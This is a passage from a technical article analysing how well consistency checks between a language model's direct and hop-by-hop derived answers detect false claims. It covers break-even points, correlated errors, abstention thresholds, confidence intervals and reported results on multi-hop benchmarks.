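As c falls, there comes a point where a flag tells one nothing. That happens when the check flags true and false claims equally often:

1 − s(1 − c) = 1 − c, which gives c = s/(1 + s)

This break-even point does not depend on the base error rate. A flag is evidence that the claim is false when c is above the break-even point, and evidence that the claim is true when c is below it. The reversal happens because, when most derived answers are wrong, a claim that agrees with one is probably wrong in the same way. For example, if c = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the break-even point is 1/3, and the check flags 80% of true claims but only 60% of false ones.

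The next table gives the longest chain for which a flag still counts against the claim, assuming c = p^k.

| Accuracy of each fact (constructed) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 34 hops | 21 hops | 15 hops |
| 0.9 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A sensible checker would stop well short of these limits. When the facts are 90% accurate, e = 0.4 and s = 0.5, precision is 0.76 at two hops, 0.68 at three and 0.56 at five. At ten it is 0.41, which is again about what random flagging achieves. In practice the direct answers would also get worse as the chain grew, which would raise precision, but only because there would be more false claims to flag.

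### When both answers fail together

The formulas so far assume that the direct and derived answers fail independently. Software engineers once made a similar assumption when they had several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to the software writer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the statistics ruled out independence at the 99% level.

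AI systems have the same problem. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes a triage system in which two agents sorted cases and each was wrong in just under 20% of them. If they had failed independently, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. As a result, 57% of the system's errors occurred where the agents agreed, so checking for disagreement could not have caught them.

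Wrong answers also coincide more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). The more accurate the models, the more their errors matched. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead takes all cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share where both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models on a set of science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

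These studies compare different models or agents, but the check compares two answers from one model, whose errors are probably more alike. Therefore, s = 0.5 is a convenient guess and may be too low.

In the following constructed example, errors do occur together. As before, there are 1,000 questions, 400 false direct answers and 810 correct derived answers.

| Constructed example | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong, and different from the derived one | Direct answer wrong, and the same as the derived one | Total |
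|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived answer right | 560 | 250 | – | 810 |
| Derived answer wrong | 40 | 30 | 120 | 190 |

The check flags 250 + 30 + 40 = 320 answers, of which 280 are false. Precision is 280/320, or 0.875, and recall is 280/400, or 0.70. With independent errors, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.905.

The first change is that both answers are now wrong on 150 questions, compared with 76 under independence. The model's false facts fall mostly on questions where its direct answer is also false, so the check wrongly flags fewer true claims and precision rises. The second change is that when both answers are wrong, they now match 80% of the time instead of 50%, so the check misses more errors. With only the first change, precision would be 0.89 and recall 0.81.

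The AUROC falls from about 0.86 to 0.82, and the check misses 120 false claims, up from 38. Someone who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the errors had become less of a problem.

The formulas still work if c splits into two quantities. Let c₁ be the chance that the derived answer is right when the direct answer is false, and c₀ the same chance when the direct answer is true. Then:

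recall = 1 − s(1 − c₁)

false-alarm rate = 1 − c₀

In the constructed example, c₁ is 250/400, or 0.625, and c₀ is 560/600, or about 0.93. A flag is evidence against the claim if c₀ exceeds s(1 − c₁), which is 0.30 here.

### Replacing the answer or abstaining

Once the check has flagged a direct answer, a system can keep it, replace it with the derived answer, or abstain by returning "I don't know". High precision means that the flagged answer is probably wrong, but the derived answer may be wrong as well, so high precision is not enough to choose among these options.

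Replacing every flagged answer with the derived one is the same as always giving the derived answer, because the direct and derived answers match whenever the check doesn't flag. Accuracy therefore changes from 1 − e to c, and replacement helps only if the derived answers are more accurate overall than the direct ones. This holds whether or not the errors are independent.

The table divides the flagged answers by which of the two was right. The last two rows are measurements by Madhwal and colleagues, who compared the model's direct answers with answers it reached by working through all the sub-questions in a single call.

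| Flagged answers | Only the derived answer right | Only the direct answer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed: c = 0.81, e = 0.4, independent errors | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Constructed: c = 0.81, e = 0.4, errors go together | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Constructed: c = 0.81, e = 0.1, independent errors | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| Measured: GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 17.6% | 67.1% |
| Measured: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.5% |

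In the first two rows, the derived answer is a good replacement. In the third, the direct answer is still the better choice, even though it was flagged. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong in two thirds of the disagreements. The models lacked the knowledge, so choosing between their two answers would seldom have helped, and abstaining is the obvious choice. These figures are averages, and the results vary by dataset. In the disagreements on Bamboogle, only GPT-5.1's derived answer was right 38% of the time, and only its direct answer was right 19% of the time. On CRAG, another dataset, the figures were 10% and 11%.

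Whether to abstain also depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs m points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer is right with probability q, giving it earns q − m(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 0 only when:

q > m/(m + 1)

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970 that weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of m = 4 to score assistants that answer from a collection of documents, so they should answer only when they are at least 80% confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in a test's instructions, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly. A threshold of 90%, for instance, corresponds to a penalty of 9 points.

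Applied to the constructed example in which errors go together, the rule gives these total scores for 1,000 questions:

| Policy (constructed example) | A wrong answer costs 1 | A wrong answer costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the direct answer | 200 | −1,000 |
| Replace flagged answers | 620 | 50 |
| Abstain on flagged answers | 440 | 80 |

When a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is better than abstaining if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The derived answers to flagged questions are right 78% of the time, so replacing the original answers with them is better than abstaining. When a wrong answer loses 4 points, the threshold is 80%, and abstaining is slightly better.

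The same rule applies to the unflagged answers. In this example, 560 of the 680 (82%) are right. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, even these would fall below the 90% threshold, and the best policy would be to answer none of the questions without further evidence.

### Estimating the quantities from a labelled sample

A checker has to estimate e, c and s by finding the true answers to a sample of questions. For each question, the checker records whether the direct answer is right, whether the derived answer is right, and whether the two match. The counts fill a table like the one for the 1,000 questions, so the checker doesn't need to assume independence.

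Precision alone needs only a random sample of flagged answers. Suppose, as a constructed example, that someone looks up 40 of them and finds that 30 are false. The estimate is 75%, but with so few labels it is rough. The Wilson interval is a good way to show how rough. With x̂ for the observed share, n for the number of labels and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

(x̂ + z²/2n ± z√(x̂(1 − x̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

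For 30 out of 40, this gives a range of about 60% to 86%. With four times as many labels and the same share, 120 out of 160, the range would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable for small samples. If all 10 flagged answers turn out to be false, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that even with 100 questions, textbook intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, is also unreliable for small samples. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true value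 only 69% of the time with 15 data points and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% throughout.

Recall is harder to estimate, because the errors the check missed are among the answers it did not flag. Suppose, in the same constructed example, that the 40 labelled flags came from 400 flags in a run of 2,000 answers. The checker also labels 80 of the 1,600 unflagged answers and finds 8 false. Scaled up to the full run, the check caught an estimated 300 false answers and missed 160, for a recall of 65%. But the interval for 8 out of 80 runs from about 5% to 19%, and this uncertainty alone gives a range for recall of about 50% to 78%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into unflagged answers if recall matters.

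The sample for measuring recall has to consist of errors that the model really made, although planting errors may take less work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted errors to test a program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that the program reported in 60 papers, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the program found 60% of them. This method would not work well for a check on a model's own facts, because the check misses errors that match the model's false facts, and planted errors seldom match them. For example, if someone changed the country of Turing's doctorate to Brazil, the check would flag it whether the model's atomic facts led to the United States or to the United Kingdom.

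The labels should also come from people or reliable sources. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The check is most likely to miss those same errors, so a model grader would make recall look better than it is.

Ten questions about Turing's doctorate may all depend on whether the model answers "Princeton" or "Cambridge", so they provide much less information than ten questions about different people. Bowyer and colleagues found that methods that ignored such groups gave intervals that were too narrow. A common correction did not fix this in small samples, and only a method that explicitly modelled the groups did. The simplest precaution is to sample one question per person. For measures that combine several counts, such as recall, Bowyer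 and colleagues suggest simulating many tables of outcomes consistent with the observed counts and computing the interval from the results.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, estimated the accuracy of several classifiers without labels, using how often the classifiers agreed and how often their answers broke logical rules. Their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. The method assumes that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right. This is the assumption that most needs testing when the direct and derived answers come from a single model, so at least some labels are necessary.

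A sample also has to resemble the questions the check will be used on later. In the constructed example where errors occur together, recall is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is about 0.07, which gives a precision of 0.875. If those two rates stayed the same but the base error rate dropped from 40% to 10%, precision would fall to 0.54.

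## What experiments on multi-hop questions have measured

Two studies from 2026 compared direct and derived answers on real questions, so they measured quantities that had to be assumed in the constructed examples. In both, the experimenters asked a model a composed question, then asked the same model each hop separately and in order, inserting each answer into the next question.

### Abstaining when the answers disagree

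Madhwal and colleagues turned the comparison into a rule they call disagreement-based abstention, under which the system returns "I don't know" if a model's direct and derived answers differ. They tested it with nine models on the 1,433 questions whose splits they had checked by hand. The questions come from six benchmarks. Some need two hops, such as finding when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location. Others need several, such as finding how many more home runs one baseball player hit than another when both players are described but not named.

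The researchers gave the models no access to documents or search and instructed them to give their best answer even when unsure. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answers change over time. Both kinds of question commonly cause false alarms, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms in daily use.

The derived answers came in two versions, one from a single call with all the sub-questions and one from separate calls that left out the original question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the nine models, judged which answers were right and which pairs of answers matched. It could accept numbers within 5% of each other, but dates had to match exactly.

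The table gives F1 and AUROC for the single-call version. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F1 needs a baseline because even a detector that flags every answer scores 2e/(1 + e), where e is the model's error rate, since its recall is 1 and its precision is e. The numbers in brackets are this baseline, calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Questions | GPT-5.1: F1 | AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B: F1 | AUROC | Qwen3 8B: F1 | AUROC |
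|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.73 (0.27) | 0.81 | 0.92 (0.71) | 0.91 | 0.93 (0.94) | 0.82 |
| Mintaka | 0.43 (0.24) | 0.65 | 0.77 (0.55) | 0.81 | 0.87 (0.86) | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 (0.42) | 0.79 | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.81 | 0.87 (0.88) | 0.76 |
| CRAG | 0.53 (0.52) | 0.67 | 0.71 (0.74) | 0.71 | 0.89 (0.89) | 0.73 |
| FRAMES | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.71 | 0.89 (0.85) | 0.78 | 0.93 (0.94) | 0.74 |
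| MuSiQue | 0.66 (0.63) | 0.72 | 0.86 (0.86) | 0.74 | 0.91 (0.94) | 0.65 |

Qwen3 8B has the highest F1 scores, but flagging every answer would have scored as well or slightly better on five of the six sets. The model got 75–88% of its direct answers wrong, and the rule made it abstain on 69–87% of the questions. Its AUROC is more informative and shows that its disagreements separated false answers from true ones to some degree.

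The rule succeeded most clearly with Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle. The model got 54% of its direct answers wrong, and the rule flagged 90% of these errors with few false alarms.

GPT-5.1 contradicted itself much less often, on 6% (Mintaka) to 35% (MuSiQue) of the questions. It ran with medium reasoning, so it had probably worked through the hops before giving its "direct" answer. Its single-call derived answers were no more accurate overall than its direct ones and stayed within about three points of them on every set, so replacing its flagged answers would have gained little. For Llama 3.3 70B, the derived answers were more accurate on all six sets, by 5 to 27 points, so replacement would have improved accuracy.

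### Precision, recall and false alarms

The next table shows precision and recall for four of the benchmarks, mostly for the version with separate calls.

| Model | Bamboogle | Mintaka | FRAMES | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, base error rate | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| single call, precision / recall | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| separate calls, precision / recall | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
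| Llama 3.3 70B, base error rate | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| separate calls, precision / recall | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B, base error rate | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| separate calls, precision / recall | 0.99 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.87 |

Precision is highest for the weakest model, but much of that comes from its high base error rate. On FRAMES, a flag raised the chance that a Qwen3 8B answer was false only from 88% to 94%. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, a flag from the single-call version was far more informative, raising that chance from 15% to 86%. However, GPT-5.1 gave only 19 false answers there, and the rule caught 12 of them. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 19 runs from about 41% to 81%, so the difference between recall of 0.63 and 0.47 on this set may be due to chance.

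Madhwal and colleagues also report a ratio they call the reliability multiplier:

RM = correct direct answers without a flag / correct direct answers with a flag

Because these two groups make up all the correct direct answers, the ratio gives the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = 1/(1 + RM)

For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle with a single call, RM is 20.2, so the rule flagged about 5% of the model's true answers. For Mistral 7B on CRAG with separate calls, RM is 0.5, so the rule flagged two thirds of that model's true answers.

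These rates don't fully fit the other results. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, the precision and recall imply that the rule flagged 2 of 104 true answers (2%), about three fewer than the reported rate implies. The mismatch is more serious for Mistral 7B, whose AUROC of 0.73 on CRAG means that recall must exceed the false-alarm rate by 46 percentage points. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed 54%, and either the reported two thirds is too high or the AUROC is wrong. Either way, the rule rejected many true answers from the smallest models.

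A high RM doesn't mean a detector finds errors, because the ratio leaves out the false answers. A detector that never flagged anything would have an infinite RM. On Mintaka, GPT-5.1 had an RM of 42 with a single call, but the rule caught only 32% of its errors.

When the two answers disagreed, both were wrong about 67% of the time for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5.1, the share was 43% on Bamboogle and 79% on CRAG. These cases do not hurt detection, because a flag is correct whenever the direct answer is false.

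Precision also appears higher in this breakdown than in the table. The direct answer was right and the derived one wrong in 19% of GPT-5.1's disagreements on FRAMES, which would make precision 81%, compared with 66% in the table. The difference may arise because the breakdown has no group for pairs where the judge accepted both answers as right but not as equivalent.

### Comparison with "Are you sure?" and resampling

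The simplest alternative to disagreement-based abstention is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is sure, and abstain if it replies "no". The single-call version of disagreement-based abstention had a higher AUROC than this method in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The usual problem with asking was low recall. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, for example, asking caught 37% of the errors, while disagreement caught 90%.

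Both exceptions involved GPT-5.1. On Mintaka the difference was negligible (0.65 against 0.66), but on CRAG the disagreement rule was clearly worse:

| GPT-5.1 on CRAG | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, single call | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Abstain if either one objects (single call) | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The rule caught only about 40% of the errors here, because the model usually gave the same false answer both ways. The same problem appeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro on CRAG, where disagreement had an F1 of 0.45 and asking had an F1 of 0.66. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the low catch rate, since GPT-5.1 made more errors on MuSiQue than on CRAG, yet the rule caught about 60% of its MuSiQue errors.

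GPT-5.1 sometimes repeated an answer but expressed doubt when asked "Are you sure?", so the question and the disagreement check catch different errors. Combining them gave GPT-5.1 a higher AUROC than disagreement alone on five of the six sets. For the two smaller models in the main comparison, adding the question lowered AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra errors caught. "Are you sure?" is worth adding for a strong model, after a test on labelled questions.

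In a third method, the original prompt allowed the answer "I don't know" and included 15 worked examples, four of which used that answer. For GPT-5.1, this gave an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71, lower than that of single-call disagreement on every dataset except CRAG.

Madhwal and colleagues tested resampling by collecting seven direct answers per question and abstaining unless at least four agreed. This caught only 5–18% of GPT-5.1's errors on four benchmarks, but the threshold is lenient because a model can quite easily repeat a false answer four times out of seven. When they instead used the number of matching answers as a score, the best cut-off was six or seven out of seven, and most of disagreement's advantage over resampling disappeared, as these averages over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue show.

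| Model | Resampling, AUROC | Disagreement (single call), AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only Llama 3.3 70B shows a large difference, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro resampling was slightly ahead.

These two also use similar numbers of tokens. A direct answer took an average of 833 tokens, including the prompt. Asking "Are you sure?" raised this to 1,054. Disagreement took 4,702 tokens with a single call for the sub-questions and 4,912 with separate calls, nearly six times as many as the direct answer. Resampling took 5,420. Most of the extra tokens for disagreement were in the prompts, while the text the models wrote grew only about 2.5 to 2.7 times.

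These figures leave out the work of splitting the questions. To test whether a model could do the splitting, the researchers had Qwen2.5 72B write splits, checked 120 of them, and found 103 (86%) valid. If an invalid split usually leads to a different answer, the other 14% would add many false alarms for a model like GPT-5.1, which otherwise has few.

### Operadic consistency

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) scores the agreement between direct and derived answers from 0 to 1. The name comes from operads, the mathematical structures that Bottman and Richardson use to describe how questions fit inside one another. The experiments use only two-hop chains, so each question takes three calls, one for the direct answer and one for each hop.

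The main test covers twelve standard models and 403 to 625 questions from each of four benchmarks. The models whose size is public have 4 to 671 billion parameters. People had split each question into its parts. The prompts asked for a short phrase without reasoning, so the answers are closer than GPT-5.1's to the quick answers the check is meant for.

On two of the benchmarks, MuSiQue and DROP, every prompt included a passage containing the relevant information, so these questions test whether a model combines facts consistently, not whether it recalls them. HotpotQA and StrategyQA came without a passage, so their results are more relevant to a check that relies on the model's memory. Without a passage, the models answered only 15–38% of the HotpotQA questions correctly.

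On each benchmark, models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation with accuracy for this agreement rate and for resampling, which here means taking ten answers with written reasoning and measuring how well they match.

| Questions | Passage supplied | Agreement of direct and derived answers | Resampling, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No | 0.92 | 0.93 |
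| StrategyQA | No | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| DROP | Yes | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right had no significant correlation with accuracy on any of the four sets.

A new model's base error rate can be estimated from its rate of agreement, without labels for that model. Bottman and colleagues fitted a line relating agreement to accuracy across eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The prediction was off by 3.0 percentage points on average and by 13.1 at worst. With resampling, the average error was 4.6 points. The method still requires knowing how accurate the other eleven models are on the same questions, and each correlation is based on only twelve data points.

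The result on DROP also depends on what counts as agreement. Many of DROP's answers are numbers, and the researchers treated "five" and "5" as the same. When they used the benchmark's usual scoring, which counts them as different, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37 and was no longer significant. A checker that compares values without first converting them to a standard form could lose most of its signal.

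### Gains over resampling

A correlation across models can't identify which answers are false, so Bottman and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to do this by combining the agreement score with resampling. They tested it each time on a language model left out of its training data. The table shows how much AUROC rose compared with using three resampled answers alone.

| Questions | Twelve standard models | Five reasoning models |
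|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +0.092 | – |
| StrategyQA | +0.164 | +0.050 |
| MuSiQue | +0.153 | +0.052 |
| DROP | +0.117 | +0.071 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | +0.134 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero in every case. The paper describes this as a comparison at equal compute, because the agreement score and the three resampled answers take three calls each. But the combined detector needs both, so it makes six calls while resampling alone makes three, and part of the gain may come from the extra calls.

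Comparing each signal by itself avoids the problem. The researchers report how well each one predicts whether an answer is right, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the average accuracy and 1 is perfect. For the standard models, the agreement score reached 0.18 on HotpotQA, 0.20 on MuSiQue, 0.18 on StrategyQA and 0.09 on DROP. Ten resampled answers with reasoning reached 0.14, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 on the same datasets and took more than three times as many calls. Ten short answers without reasoning matched the agreement score on StrategyQA and beat it on DROP, with 0.15.

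Derived answers may be unstable on hard questions, so the researchers tested whether this instability could predict which direct answers were right as well as the agreement score does. They kept the answer to the first hop fixed and asked for the second hop ten times. Once they had accounted for the other signals, the stability of these ten answers didn't help the prediction, while the agreement score still did. The useful information therefore comes from comparing the direct answer with the derived one.

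StrategyQA's answers are all "yes" or "no", so two wrong answers to the same question always match (s = 1). Recall therefore can't exceed the share of false direct answers for which the derived answer is right. This limit makes the large gain on this set somewhat surprising, but resampling has the same limit, which may partly explain the gain.

The reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, answered about 100 questions from each of four sets. Because no splits were supplied this time, the researchers had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each written chain of reasoning and extract a first question, its answer and a follow-up question. The reasoning model then answered the follow-up question from scratch. The researchers excluded chains with no clear first step, typically 5–15% of the total.

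Alone, the agreement score now did worse than three resampled answers (0.13 against 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1). Adding it to resampling still helped, but less than it did for the standard models on the three question sets that both groups of models answered. With ten resampled answers, the gains in AUROC shrank to between 0.012 and 0.054, and the intervals for StrategyQA and DROP included zero.

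One would expect smaller gains here, because a reasoning model already partly derives its direct answer, and in this test the first hop came from the same written reasoning. The only large gain was on GSM8K, where the problem states all the facts and the errors are in the working.

### Cases behind the figures

The two papers include examples similar to each version of the Turing case. When asked to name the husband of the female star of *Gone with the Wind*, the reasoning model Cogito v2.1 directly answered Clark Gable, her co-star. When it answered in two steps, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named her two actual husbands. The answers conflicted, so the check caught the error. Gable's name, like "the United Kingdom", is strongly associated with the subject, but answering with it ignores the relation in the question.

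In a counterpart to the false "Cambridge" answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly but got an atomic fact wrong. Asked when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born, it correctly said 5 August 1948. Asked to name the artist, it said Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, and then gave a birth date for Parkinson. This one false atomic fact caused the check to flag a true claim.

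A false alarm can also come from how a question is split into steps, even when people wrote the steps. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" to the question "What mythology is the city where Eutychides was born in a part of?" In the first step, it also correctly named the city as Sicyon. But the second step asked what Sicyon is a part of without mentioning mythology, and the model answered "Corinthia", the region around the city. Bottman and colleagues count this as a failure of the signal. Neither answer is false, and a more specific second question would have avoided the conflict.

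The check missed an error by the same model on the question "What place gets the most rain where Sandy High School is?" The model placed the school in Oregon and answered "coastal mountains" by both routes. The expected answer was "the Coast Range", so the scoring counted the direct answer as false and unflagged. The answer is more vague than wrong, and a human judge might well have accepted it. Some of the missed errors in these statistics are probably similar, which would make the measured recall slightly too low.

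Some conflicts are hard to classify. Asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through the intermediate answer Lahore, while the answer key had 310 km². The two answers may be about different cities, because Punjab is both a province of Pakistan, where Lahore is, and a state of India, where the largest city is Ludhiana. Madhwal and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to inconsistent knowledge of city boundaries. They had filtered out ambiguous questions, but this one passed the filter.

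### From a chain of questions to a closure

Both studies start with the question being checked and query the model only for the facts in its chain of hops. Neither collects a set of facts in advance, derives its closure or resolves its conflicts. Their precision and recall figures therefore describe querying the hops in order, and a closure built in advance could do better or worse.

Checking claims against a closure could do worse because a program has to join the facts. A model can infer from the next question which Princeton is meant, but a program has to match the name to an entry in its fact set, and a wrong match produces a false derived answer from true facts. The prompts in the first study also required an answer at every step, so there was always an answer to compare, whereas a closure often leaves a claim undecided.

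A false fact could also affect more verdicts in a shared fact set than it did in the experiments, where a wrong answer about one artist affected one question. If the set wrongly said that Turing took his doctorate at Cambridge, the error could distort the verdict on every claim that depends on where he took it. Two fact sets with the same overall accuracy could therefore perform very differently, depending on which facts were wrong and how many claims relied on them.

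However, a closure can expose conflicts that these experiments could not detect. They compared two answers to one question, so they would miss a model dating someone's doctorate to a year before the university existed, unless the question asked about it. A direct test could use the same 1,433 questions, with facts the model gave before anyone chose the questions, and compare the resulting flags with those from asking the hops in order.

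## False facts that produce no contradiction

Suppose the model answers "University of Cambridge" all ten times it is asked where Turing earned his doctorate. The closure then places his doctorate in the United Kingdom, and if the model's direct answer is also "the United Kingdom", the program returns SUPPORTED for a false claim. In the formula for recall, s measures such matches between wrong answers.

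Asking more questions may not help. The reverse question in the Turing records uses the university from the first answer, so the checker asks who took a doctorate at Cambridge in the 1930s and never asks about Princeton. A fact set built in advance is more likely to expose the error, because it may list Turing among the people who took a doctorate at Princeton, which contradicts the Cambridge answer if he took only one doctorate. Without such a fact, "Cambridge" supports every false claim that depends on it, such as the claim that Turing's doctorate came from a university founded in the Middle Ages.

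### When the answer came by another route

A false fact does cause a contradiction if the model reached its composed answer without using it. For example, if the training texts mentioned that Turing spent two years in America working on his doctorate, the model could answer the composed question directly with "the United States" and still answer "Cambridge" to the one-hop question. The check then wrongly flags the composed answer, but a reviewer who looks up the facts behind the flag will find the Cambridge error, which repeating the one-hop question would never have exposed.

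Madhwal and colleagues report a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. When it answered directly, it gave the expected answer, the Wilshire Grand Center. When it worked in steps, it named California and then the Salesforce Tower. The Wilshire Grand is taller only if its spire counts. They suggest that in such cases the model takes a shortcut to the right answer and lacks the facts that would justify it.

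Such separate routes are common in quick answers. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off, using only chains whose single facts the model had answered correctly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models still got only 37–64% of the two-hop questions right from memory. Zhang and colleagues blamed such failures mainly on second facts that the model had seen in training only on their own, and *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports the same problem for first facts. A quick composed answer therefore often depends little on the single facts, whether those are true or false.

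### Written reasoning ties the answer to the facts

Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. Every model then answered all the two-hop questions correctly, and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. A model that reasons in writing puts facts into its own context in much the same way, so its answer should nearly always follow from what it has written. If it writes "Turing took his doctorate at Cambridge", it will answer "the United Kingdom", even if it would have answered "the United States" without writing anything first.

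When the checker later queries the model about where Turing took his doctorate, the model is likely to answer "Cambridge" again. The direct and derived answers then come from the same false fact, so comparing them tests little more than whether the model can combine two statements.

In the constructed example with 1,000 questions, 810 derived answers were right and 400 direct answers were wrong. In the extreme case, if the model writes out its steps, always uses the facts it will later give the checker, and always joins them correctly, every direct answer equals the derived one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, but the check flags nothing, so its recall is zero. It misses all 190 false answers, compared with 38 to 120 without reasoning.

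Real models don't always state the same fact both times, so some contradictions remain. But GPT-5.1, which reasoned before its direct answers, came close to always doing so on CRAG, and about a quarter of the answers it repeated there were false.

Written reasoning also weakens other detectors. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how well the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how this separation changed when they told two models to reason step by step.

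| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

With reasoning, the models made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect. In one example, a model answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", both with and without reasoning. A detector gave the answer a high suspicion score without reasoning, but only an average score when it followed a paragraph about the Earth's orbit. AUROC may have fallen partly because reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect.

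In the main experiments, which used free-form answers, resampling held up better than methods that read the model's internal state or ask how certain it is. This doesn't settle how well comparing direct and derived answers would work, because resampling compares several answers to the same question.

### Errors that survive repetition

A stable error is a false answer that the model repeats each time it is asked. The check can still catch a stable error in the composed answer if the single facts are right. But a stable error in a single fact, such as "Cambridge", can escape both the check and resampling.

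Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty even though they have the correct knowledge, so a different question may elicit it. The false answers described in *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) seem harder to expose this way, because the model's confidence in them is unusually high and stays high when a prompt asks it to reconsider.

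Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted stable errors on two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA. They took each model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. An error was stable if the first answer was false and all 15 others had the same meaning as it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Stable errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

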